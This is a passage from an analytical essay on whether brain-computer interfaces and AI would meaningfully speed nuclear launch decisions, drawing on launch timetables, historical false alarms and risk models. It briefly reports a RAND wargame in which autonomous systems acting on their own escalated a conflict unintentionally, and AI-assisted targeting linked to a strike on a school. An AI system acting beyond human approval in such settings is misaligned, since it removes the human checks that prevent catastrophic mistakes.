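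Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals that control movement would give a much higher rate, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. A BCI that used those signals might balance a robot's legs or steady its arm, but it would not help the operator choose where to send the robot.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts that behaviour is slow but defends high-capacity implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares a BCI to a speed camera. A licence number contains little information, but the camera needs a detailed picture to read it. Angle has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound. It also counts against headbands, because even if a person's choice carries only a few bits, the blurred signal from the scalp may not be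 enough to recover them.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, though nobody has measured one. Jiang expects real but diminishing gains from better interfaces. More electrodes would reveal more brain activity, including signals for words a person is only considering and movements they might cancel. The user would then have to confirm which of these to send. If confirming took half a second, it would add almost four times the delay that the braking system removed.

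The limit of 10 bits per second applies to how much a person can choose, not to how soon a single choice takes effect. Emergency braking needs only one bit, and a BCI can deliver it 130 milliseconds sooner without the driver thinking any faster. The limit also doesn't explain why a BCI cap conveys only 0.69 bits per second, since the user could supply far more.

### Where a few hundred milliseconds matter

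A small drone flying at 100 km/h covers 3.6 metres in 130 milliseconds, and a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers about 33 metres. That could be enough to avoid a branch or another aircraft. A fast BCI is therefore most useful in an emergency manoeuvre by someone in the vehicle, when the person spots the danger before the machine does and one simple response is nearly always right. If the machine's sensors spot the danger first, it can react without waiting for the person.

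Remote operators would gain less. Suppose the video takes half a second to reach the operator and the command takes another half-second to return. With a reaction time of 660 milliseconds, the whole loop takes 1.66 seconds, and saving 130 milliseconds shortens it by 8 per cent. Software on the drone avoids both transmission delays.

A fraction of a second could also matter when calling off a strike, for example if a civilian walks into view just before impact. A false activation would do less harm than in a system that fires, because it would usually waste a drone instead of killing someone. But a P300 shows only that the operator noticed something, not that they saw a civilian. If the system stopped every strike in which something caught the operator's eye, soldiers would soon switch it off.

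Steering could also benefit because it involves many small corrections, but only if the BCI is faster than the hand. Current electrode caps are slower than a healthy operator's hand. In image searches, the time saved could add up to hours of an analyst's day, and a second look can catch a mistake before anyone acts on it.

Most command decisions take much longer than the 130 milliseconds a neural interface might save. An officer who studies a target for a minute before approving a strike would save about 0.2 per cent of that time. A nuclear decision lasts several minutes, so the proportion saved would be even smaller.

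## Where the minutes go in a nuclear launch decision

In the most detailed public timetable, the first American missile leaves its silo about 22 minutes after Russia launches an attack. Officers and leaders spend about 16 of those minutes assessing the warning, getting the president and advisers on the line, and deciding. Sending and carrying out the order takes the last five. A BCI that sped up commands might save a second or two, while shortening the discussion could save several minutes.

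### From the first sensor to the silo

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out this timetable. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, campaigned against launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. His figures are an informed estimate because the government keeps many operational details secret.

About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the missile's hot plume and send the data to warning teams. The main teams work at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. By the fourth minute they must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. If their confidence is medium or high, staff have about five minutes to contact the president and connect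 whichever advisers they can reach.

The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the possible responses, including how many civilians each would kill in Russia, and recommends one. The president can question the briefers and consult other advisers until about the 17th minute. Meanwhile, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack and update its predicted targets.

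Staff in the Pentagon's war room listen to the whole conference and, according to Blair (2018) in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, start preparing the order before the president announces a choice. Once the president chooses, they ask for a code that proves the president's identity. They then send the order straight to the crews, with the war plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews compare the codes in the order with codes in their own safes, set the targets and send the launch signals.

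The table gives the 2019 timings. The last column is an inference from Blair's description.

| Stage | Minutes after Russian launch | Duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 0 to 1 | 1 minute | The missile's ascent |
| Warning teams assess the data | 1 to 4 | 3 minutes | Checking and judgement |
| Staff contact the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 5 minutes | Finding and connecting people |
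| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 1 minute | Speaking and listening |
| The president consults and decides | 10 to 17 | 7 minutes | Discussion and radar confirmation |
| The president states the choice and proves identity | 17 to 17.5 | 30 seconds | Exchanging codes |
| The war room sends the order | 18 to 20 | 2 minutes | Formatting and transmission |
| Crews check the order and start the launch | 20 to 22 | 2 minutes | Comparing codes and setting targets |
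| Missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 minutes | A pre-programmed firing sequence |
| Russian warheads begin to arrive | 27 to 30 | | |

Radar data arrives between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, after the briefing on how to respond. A president who chose as soon as the briefing ended might be acting on satellite data alone, although American procedure calls for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. The seven minutes of consultation also allow time for the radar data to arrive. Neither a BCI nor AI can bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner.

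### Why published timings differ

Blair's figures vary. In 2018 he wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last only 30 seconds and the president might have six minutes or less to decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, gives the president two to three minutes at best. Part of the gap may be because Lewis counts only the time for weighing options, while Blair's seven minutes include updates from the briefers.

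Estimates of the time from order to launch differ partly because writers measure to different endpoints. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, puts the launch process for land-based missiles at two minutes. Favaro and Schwarz allow five minutes between the president's decision and launch. In Blair's timetable, the first missile also leaves five minutes after the decision and the last leaves after ten, but a year earlier he had written that as many as 400 could launch in under five minutes. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1975 RAND report in which missiles reached high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

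NTI gives 12 minutes for submarines, Favaro and Schwarz give 15, and Blair's 2019 timetable implies 18 to 23. These differences matter less because submarines at sea can fire after the Russian warheads have landed.

The president has finished deliberating before the five-minute process begins, though Favaro and Schwarz describe that process as leaving very little room for deliberation. If the crews and the war room worked faster, the president could decide later and still meet the deadline.

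A simple sum shows this. Let *A* be the minute when warheads arrive, *W* the minute when the president has heard the briefing, and *L* the number of minutes needed to get every missile out after the president chooses. The time left for the decision is

*D* = *A* − *W* − *L*.

Using Blair's figures, *D* is 27 − 10 − 10, or seven minutes. Cutting a minute from *W* or *L* adds a minute to *D* if nothing else changes.

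Blair writes that missiles from submarines near the coast can arrive in 15 minutes. If they threatened the silos, the same figures would give 15 − 10 − 10, or minus five minutes. Officials would have to shorten some stages or accept losing some of the missiles in the silos.

### One person's decision

Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The president can seek advice from military advisers, who must then transmit and implement the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024). According to Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020), even the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order. By law, the chain of command runs from the president through the defence secretary to the senior commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. Blair suggests that this exception explains why the launch procedure bypasses the secretary.

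A launch order is hard to stop once given. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but Blair thought it would almost certainly arrive too late.

The minutes for consultation are the most valuable in the launch sequence, but consultation is optional and sometimes fails, even without new technology. Blair writes that the ten or so advisers on the call, who include the secretaries of state and defence, only listen unless the president asks for their views. During exercises and real missile alerts, key advisers often weren't notified in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

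An earlier version of Lewis's page, NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), quotes the retired general Michael Hayden as saying that the system "is not designed to debate the decision". In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) instead describe leaders going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, with a nuclear launch as one possible outcome but not the presumed one. The president can take as long as he or she likes, or decide not to launch at all. The study, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses after Congress asked for ways to give presidents more time, draws on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises.

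Both accounts can be true. The president is legally free to wait, but in a large attack, waiting could mean losing the land-based missiles.

### Why silos set the deadline

The United States can deliver nuclear weapons with land-based ICBMs, submarines and aircraft. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and aircraft can move to safety if they have enough warning. An ICBM in a silo cannot move, so once warning teams report an attack on the silos, the president has to fire the missiles or risk losing them.

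Chambers and colleagues think this pressure would be severe only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. If an enemy targeted a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of ICBMs, as well as its submarines and bombers. They also say that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning.

Blair argued that practice differed from policy. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the military had built procedures that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead landed. Blair called this pressure "jamming" the president and wrote in 2018 that exercises still included it. Chambers and colleagues report that officials have since made the conference scripts more conversational and the training less focused on a massive attack. A better script may help a president think, but it doesn't give the president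 more time to decide.

Changing the weapons could push back the deadline for a decision much further than changing how people give orders. Blair wanted to eliminate silo-based missiles, end launch on warning, and rely on submarines that could wait months for instructions. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option of a quick launch because they think it discourages an attack on the silos. But they accept that ICBMs on mobile launchers would be harder to destroy, which would make a decision less urgent. The Obama administration considered mobile missiles and decided against them.

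Even without the silos, a president might still hurry for fear of being killed or cut off from the forces. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection throughout their flight, so an attack on Washington might come with no warning.

Much less is known about Russia and China, and there appears to be no comparable timetable for either. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, which would allow launch on warning. Its leaders might not fire that early, however. In Pavel Podvig's account of the Soviet system, Soviet leaders would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon reports that China is developing a launch-on-warning capability, known as "early warning counterstrike".

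### The time budget

Suppose BCIs saved 0.3 seconds at each of six hand-offs:

- the warning team reports to its commanders
- the commanders alert the president
- the briefer presents the options
- the president states a choice
- the war room sends the order
- the crews start the launch

The BCIs would save 1.8 seconds in total, or 0.6 per cent of a very compressed five-minute sequence. If a conference took up two of those five minutes, dropping it would save 40 per cent. Over the 22 minutes in Blair's timetable, the BCIs would save about 0.14 per cent, while removing the president's seven minutes of consultation would save 32 per cent.

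The 0.3 seconds is an assumption, and probably an overestimate, since healthy people are usually faster by hand or voice and no BCI can yet convey a set of options. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the total saving were ten times larger, it would be 18 seconds, less than a sixth of a two-minute conference. If the president had to spend two seconds confirming that the decoder had read the choice correctly, that would cancel the original saving of 1.8 seconds.

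A BCI could matter more if its designers used it to justify removing a step. Launch crews take about two minutes to check the order and prepare the missiles. A network that skipped the check might save much of that time, but the saving would come from skipping the check, not from the BCI.

The most likely nuclear decision may also be much slower than the one in Blair's timetable. Chambers and colleagues think the United States is most likely to consider a quick nuclear strike after an enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war. Leaders might then have hours or days to decide. In a six-hour decision, 1.8 seconds is one part in 12,000.

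### What officials plan for AI

AI could save more time than a BCI because it could help with assessment, which takes minutes. In 2018 the Pentagon approved requirements for a tool to support the president's decisions, and the Air Force is leading its development. Chambers and colleagues write that without this tool, the president would probably learn about an attack from a voice or video call. A clear visual display could help the president grasp the situation more easily and leave more time for discussion.

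General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, described its plan to speed up decisions with AI in a March 2025 statement to the Senate, HSToday notes. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has put more emphasis on the human role. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he says AI will help people make key decisions but will not replace them. He expects it to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could. But he says the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology, partly because agencies keep intelligence data to themselves.

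In the most recent plan, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines warning data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and finds connections that analysts might miss, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect when a faulty sensor has caused an alert.

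These uses could make a warning more reliable as well as faster. However, Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a real threat also requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which AI may lack.

Progress on AI in nuclear operations may be slow. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it was still working on AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack.

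### Who gets the saved minutes

Supporters hope leaders would use the saved time to think. Chambers and colleagues say leaders could use time saved by better sensors to consult advisers and compare responses. Durkalec and colleagues also expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time, and think some deliberation is likely even in a very sudden attack.

The possible gain is limited because the missile's flight time stays the same. By Blair's figures, instant detection would save one minute and instant assessment another three, so the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. That would be a large improvement, but no real system could achieve it without giving up human checks on the warning.

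Chambers and colleagues see more promise in signs that appear before any launch, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. These could prompt leaders to discuss their options earlier. Correll's early signs of change might do the same. Analysts could read too much into such signs, but Chambers and colleagues think a false sign would do limited harm if it led only to planning.

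Critics doubt that the time would stay with the president. Blair wrote that President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to find ways to increase decision time, yet exercises continued to put the president under severe time pressure. To relieve the pressure, officials had begun to alert presidents earlier, when the officials knew less about the threat. As a result, presidents had several times heard about ambiguous threats in progress, which had not happened even in the closest calls of the Cold War. Blair also attributes these alerts to missile launches becoming more frequent and harder to assess.

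The history of launch on warning gives critics some support. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested firing on warning as the best answer to a possible surprise attack by Soviet submarines on the silos. The option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It is possible only if detection, decision and launch all fit within the incoming missiles' flight time. Fast warning and communications therefore made a very rushed decision possible. A slower system would have forced leaders to wait until after the attack, though nobody can know whether they would have used the extra time well.

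Faster communication can also give leaders more time. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year, the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link that removed most of that delay. This is only a loose comparison to a launch decision, because no missiles were in flight and the leaders were communicating with each other, not ordering an attack.

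An adversary's new weapons could also offset the time saved. Chambers and colleagues warn that advanced cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvrable weapons could shorten the warning. If AI gave the president four more minutes but a new weapon arrived three minutes sooner, the president would gain only one minute. The loss would be the same even if the adversary had built the weapon for another reason, such as getting past missile defences.

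Experience with conventional targeting gives cause for concern. Agahi reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, AI greatly reduced the time the US military needed to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The strike alone does not show whether a slower process would have caught the error.

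Exercises could settle part of the dispute. Chambers and colleagues suggest having a former elected official or someone close to the president play the role of president. Officials could simulate the same attack with and without a new tool, then record how long the participants talked, how many advisers joined and whether the radar reports had arrived before the acting president decided. If the tool saved two minutes and the acting president decided two minutes earlier, the result would support the critics.

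## Whether less time makes escalation more likely

Losing several minutes would probably make a mistaken launch more likely, because officers use those minutes to check an alarm against other sensors. A BCI by itself seems likely to change the decision time by a second or two at most, which would hardly matter. Past false alarms and mathematical models both support this view, although neither can show how often a hurried leader would order a launch. According to deterrence theory, a government might also strike early because it believes its enemy can decide faster, even if that belief is wrong.

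### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered NORAD's live warning computers, and the screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A White House memo, Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, enclosed an account by the defence secretary, Harold Brown. Brown wrote that within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed details that could not have occurred in a real attack. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held a conference and dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began.

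The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six. A National Security Archive headline also gives eight, but says NORAD had by then concluded that an "attack was underway", which conflicts with both other accounts. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden writes that at least ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president.

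On 3 June 1980, at about 2.26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, describes how officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

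Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A faulty chip had replaced zeros with 2s in the messages NORAD sent to the other posts. The incident took longer to close formally. A timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* suggests that the last conference ended about half an hour after the first false display.

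The 1983 alarm began when sunlight reflected off high clouds and the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Less than five minutes after the alert began, Stanislav Petrov decided it was false, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a secondhand source for the timing. Petrov later said one of his reasons was that ground radars had detected nothing. But Physics Today notes that radar would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later, so this was weak evidence when he decided. His stronger reasons were the small number of missiles and his distrust of the new satellites.

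On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like an American Trident missile, which might have been about to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device that connected him to his military advisers. Forden infers that Yeltsin's display showed no wider attack, because Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields 24 hours a day.

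| Alarm | What the system reported | Time until doubt or dismissal | What resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | A mass attack, including more than 200 submarine missiles | Doubts within 1 minute, dismissal in 6 to 8 | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| 1980 | Two submarine missiles, then changing numbers | Within minutes | Sensors showed nothing and the displays disagreed |
| 1983 | Five land-based missiles | Under 5 minutes | Petrov's judgement that the attack was too small to be real |
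| 1995 | One missile resembling a Trident | Probably under 10 minutes | The rocket flew away from Russia, and satellites probably showed no other launches |

### What officers did with the minutes

There is no sign that a second or two affected the outcome in any of these cases. In 1979 and 1980, officers needed enough time to check a separate source of data and make phone calls. A BCI that sent their commands slightly faster would have changed little, but a procedure that passed the first display straight to the president would have skipped the checks that exposed the mistake.

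Some alarms take minutes to resolve however fast people work. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of an exercise. One of them might have hit an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened a threat conference. Because the missiles were real, the officers could not dismiss the alarm as a computer fault and had to wait for tracking data. According to a document published by the National Security Archive, they ended the conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

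After the June 1980 alarms, officials slowed one response down. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Under new instructions, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), President Carter's national security adviser, a secure phone line would link the command centres until officials had finished reviewing the system, so that people could overrule a false display by talking to each other.

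One of these alarms came close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that an assistant woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) placed the incident on 9 November 1979. However, Forden puts the alarm of that date shortly before 9 a.m., and the Arms Control Association dates the call to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at 3 a.m.

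In another case, the warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom, the assistant in Gates's story, told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. This was probably the alarm of 3 October 1979 in Hart and Goldwater's list, when part of an old rocket falling out of orbit registered on radar as a missile. Alarms about nearby submarines leave the least time for checking, since one minute is a large share of four or five.

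These episodes are better evidence of how people catch mistakes than of how often they would miss them. All ended without a launch, and no similar record exists of leaders who had half as much time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Forden thinks that if the 1983 system had reported hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake, although Pavel Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes this seem less likely.

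A rule that always favours doubt would also be risky. Hart and Goldwater described "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An enemy that understood this might try to create false alarms before attacking.

### Modelling the race against the clock

False alarms, unlike nuclear wars, have been common enough to analyze statistically. In 1979 the American warning system prompted 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

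Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD data to model the warning and launch sequence mathematically. They found that in a major crisis, leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning. The researchers thought both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. Under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

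That is much less than a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in a crisis, because a leader could still refuse to launch. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy officer's thesis, had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey on similar grounds. They had counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed automatic retaliation if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh objected that some of these conferences concerned real Soviet test launches, and that people made judgements throughout the process. Part of this criticism may also apply to the 1986 estimate.

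*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fuller model that includes the leader's choice. The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. A mistaken launch requires a false alarm, a decision to take the alarm to the leader, and an order to launch. The model assumes that alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, and it multiplies that rate by the probability of each later step. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can also reach the leader if officers fail to resolve it in time.

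Let *w* be the decision time and *y* the average time that officers need to resolve an alarm. The model assumes that the chance of resolving it in the next minute stays the same however long it has lasted. The share of alarms still unresolved when decision time runs out is then

*P* = exp(−*w*/*y*).

In a separate *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues give *y* a most likely value of 3.5 minutes and a range of one to six. They take their decision times from Wallace and colleagues. The table applies the formula to their most likely values for a crisis. The last two columns show the results if leaders had slightly less time. The 1.8 seconds is the total saved by the six faster hand-offs in the earlier example, treated here as time lost.

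| Apparent attack in a crisis | Decision time | Alarms unresolved | With 1.8 seconds less | With 2 minutes less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the United States, land-based missiles | 20.25 minutes | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| On Russia, land-based missiles | 16 minutes | 1.03% | 1.04% | 1.83% |
| On the United States, submarine missiles | 3.25 minutes | 39.5% | 39.9% | 70.0% |
| On Russia, submarine missiles | About 0 | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |

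Favaro and Schwarz ask what a few additional seconds or minutes are worth in a nuclear decision. By these figures, losing 1.8 seconds changes the share of unresolved alarms by less than 1%, while losing two minutes multiplies it by almost 1.8 for land-based missiles. The absolute change is largest when a submarine seems to have fired at the United States. Russia's leaders would lose little time in the submarine case because they already have almost none in the model.

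Even if only a small share of alarms outlast the decision time, frequent alarms make it more likely that at least one will. The model's data include a year with 149 conferences about possible threats, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. The chance that at least one of those 12 would outlast the decision time is about 4 per cent if they all resembled land-based attacks on the United States, and about 99 per cent if they all resembled submarine attacks. This helps explain how Wallace and colleagues could reach a figure as high as 50 per cent.

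Whether the 1979 alarm was resolved quickly enough depends on whether resolving it means dismissing it or seriously doubting it. By Brown's account, officers dismissed it in just under six minutes, which would have been too late for a president with 3.25 minutes to decide. But they had serious doubts within one minute, and a president who heard those doubts might have waited.

### What the model estimates

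Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, with a mean of about 2 per cent and a median of 0.9 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

They also tested a change that would give leaders more time. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could trust that the other had done so, a submarine attack would take about as long to arrive as a land-based one. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, or from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent in the version where only crises are dangerous. Even if only one country moved its submarines, the risk would fall by roughly half.

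This supports the view that minutes matter, but it follows largely from the model's assumptions. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers resolve alarms at the same rate whatever the deadline, so a later deadline always leaves fewer alarms unresolved. They don't model whether a president with more time would think more clearly, or whether officials would use the extra minutes for something else.

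The least certain input is the leader's decision. Barrett and colleagues found no historical case of a leader facing a top-level false alarm during a crisis between the two countries, so they treated every probability of launch, from zero to one, as equally likely. This gives an average of 50 per cent. For calmer periods they had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowers the average to a third. Both averages reflect the lack of evidence about how leaders behave.

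The rest of the data is also thin. The alarm rates come from the United States between 1977 and 1983, and the model applies them to Russia too. Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when no such war occurred. The absence of war over that period would cast doubt on an average estimate above 8 per cent a year, but it is consistent with both 2 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

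### More time from weaker evidence

A government can lengthen its decision time by accepting less evidence. Specialists often distinguish between two policies for firing before enemy warheads arrive. Under "launch under attack", both satellites and radar must indicate incoming missiles. Under "launch on warning" in its narrow sense, either is enough, so the leader can start deciding sooner. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time for an American president facing land-based missiles at 15.25 minutes when both kinds of sensor are required and 20.25 minutes when one is enough.

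The extra five minutes come from not waiting for the second sensor, but officers exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 by checking one source against another. Marsh concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. More decision time is therefore safer only if the evidence is equally good. A president might do better with ten minutes after radar confirmation than with fifteen minutes and a single satellite report.

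In a crisis, the standard of evidence may fall without anyone deciding to lower it. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and "strategic intelligence", meaning information that an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. Severe political tension could count as one, so a single false sensor report could then be enough to produce the warning. Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. A faster link between officers would not fix either problem.

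### Experiments on hurried choices

The neuroscientist Moran Cerf told the Deccan Herald that "compressed time is bad for most decisions and most people". He has proposed changing American launch procedures so that a president would not have to decide immediately. But the studies from his project that the newspaper describes did not test whether time pressure makes decisions worse. In one, people pretending to be merchants made riskier decisions about unidentified fruit of unknown value. Cerf thinks this is relevant to nuclear decisions because they also involve uncertainty. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decision-making, objected to using such research to give "advice on the fate of the world".

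An experiment by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt comes much closer to the real situation. They used virtual reality to put participants in the position of a US president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack and has about 15 minutes to respond. Most of the early participants chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons, though they knew that nobody would die. This suggests that ordinary people may accept the options in front of them under pressure, but the result does not isolate the effect of time. Researchers would have to give otherwise identical groups different deadlines to measure that effect. They would also need some trials in which the warning was false, since retaliating against a real attack differs from starting a war by mistake.

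Time pressure does not always make people take more risks. Durkalec and colleagues point out that people usually accept riskier bets to avoid losing money than to win the same amount. In a 2013 experiment with gambles, Martin Kocher and colleagues found that time pressure made people more cautious about possible losses and had no clear effect when they could only gain. It is hard to say whether waiting or launching is more cautious in a nuclear alarm. A president might see waiting as the risk, because the missiles in the silos could be lost, or launching as the risk, because the alarm could be false.

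In a RAND wargame published in 2020 and set in East Asia, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game can show a plausible way for a conflict to escalate, but it cannot show how often that would happen. The systems in the game also acted on their own. The result might have been different if people had approved each action through a BCI and had time to understand what they were approving.

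### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists use evidence-accumulation models to explain why quick decisions are often less accurate. In these models, a person choosing between two answers collects noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. Drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and noise is the random variation around that rate. A lower threshold produces faster answers but makes noise more likely to carry the total to the threshold for the wrong answer.

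Suppose that a person starts midway between the two answers. If the threshold is *a*, the drift is *v* and the noise is 1, the chance of an error is

1 / (1 + exp(2*av*)),

and the average decision time is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The times are in arbitrary units.

| Threshold | Drift | Average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
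| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.8% |

Halving the threshold cuts the average time by about 60 per cent and makes errors more than six times as common. This example illustrates a general trade-off between speed and accuracy. It is not an estimate of how often anyone would launch by mistake, because nobody knows the drift or threshold of a president in a nuclear crisis, and a group that argues and phones for more data does not decide like one person watching a noisy signal.

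In the last row, the evidence is twice as informative as in the first, so a person can decide four times as fast without making more errors. A tool that immediately showed officers which sensors disagreed might improve the evidence in this way. A BCI for sending commands would leave the evidence unchanged and shorten only the time between deciding and responding, which the model treats as a separate delay. This would not reduce accuracy, and if the deadline stayed fixed, it would leave slightly more time to collect evidence. Accuracy would fall if designers or commanders lowered the threshold to make the whole process faster.

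Even a high threshold may not be enough when real attacks are rare. A person who decides that an attack is real has evidence favouring that answer by about 55 to 1 in the first row and about 7 to 1 in the second. If only one alarm in a thousand were real, the chance of a real attack after such a decision would be about 5 per cent in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second. Most decisions that an attack was under way would therefore be wrong, and officers would still need to check with an independent sensor before anyone acted.

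### Fear of a faster enemy

A government might also strike before any alarm because it expects an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He compared it to a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might shoot first. Each also knows that the other is thinking the same way, which gives both another reason to shoot.

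Crisis instability is the same situation between states: each side has reason to strike first because it fears the other will. A little algebra shows how speed comes into it. Let *F* be the cost to a government of starting a nuclear war, and let *S* be the cost of suffering the first strike. If the government thinks the enemy will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*. On this narrow calculation, striking first looks better when

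*p* > *F*/*S*.

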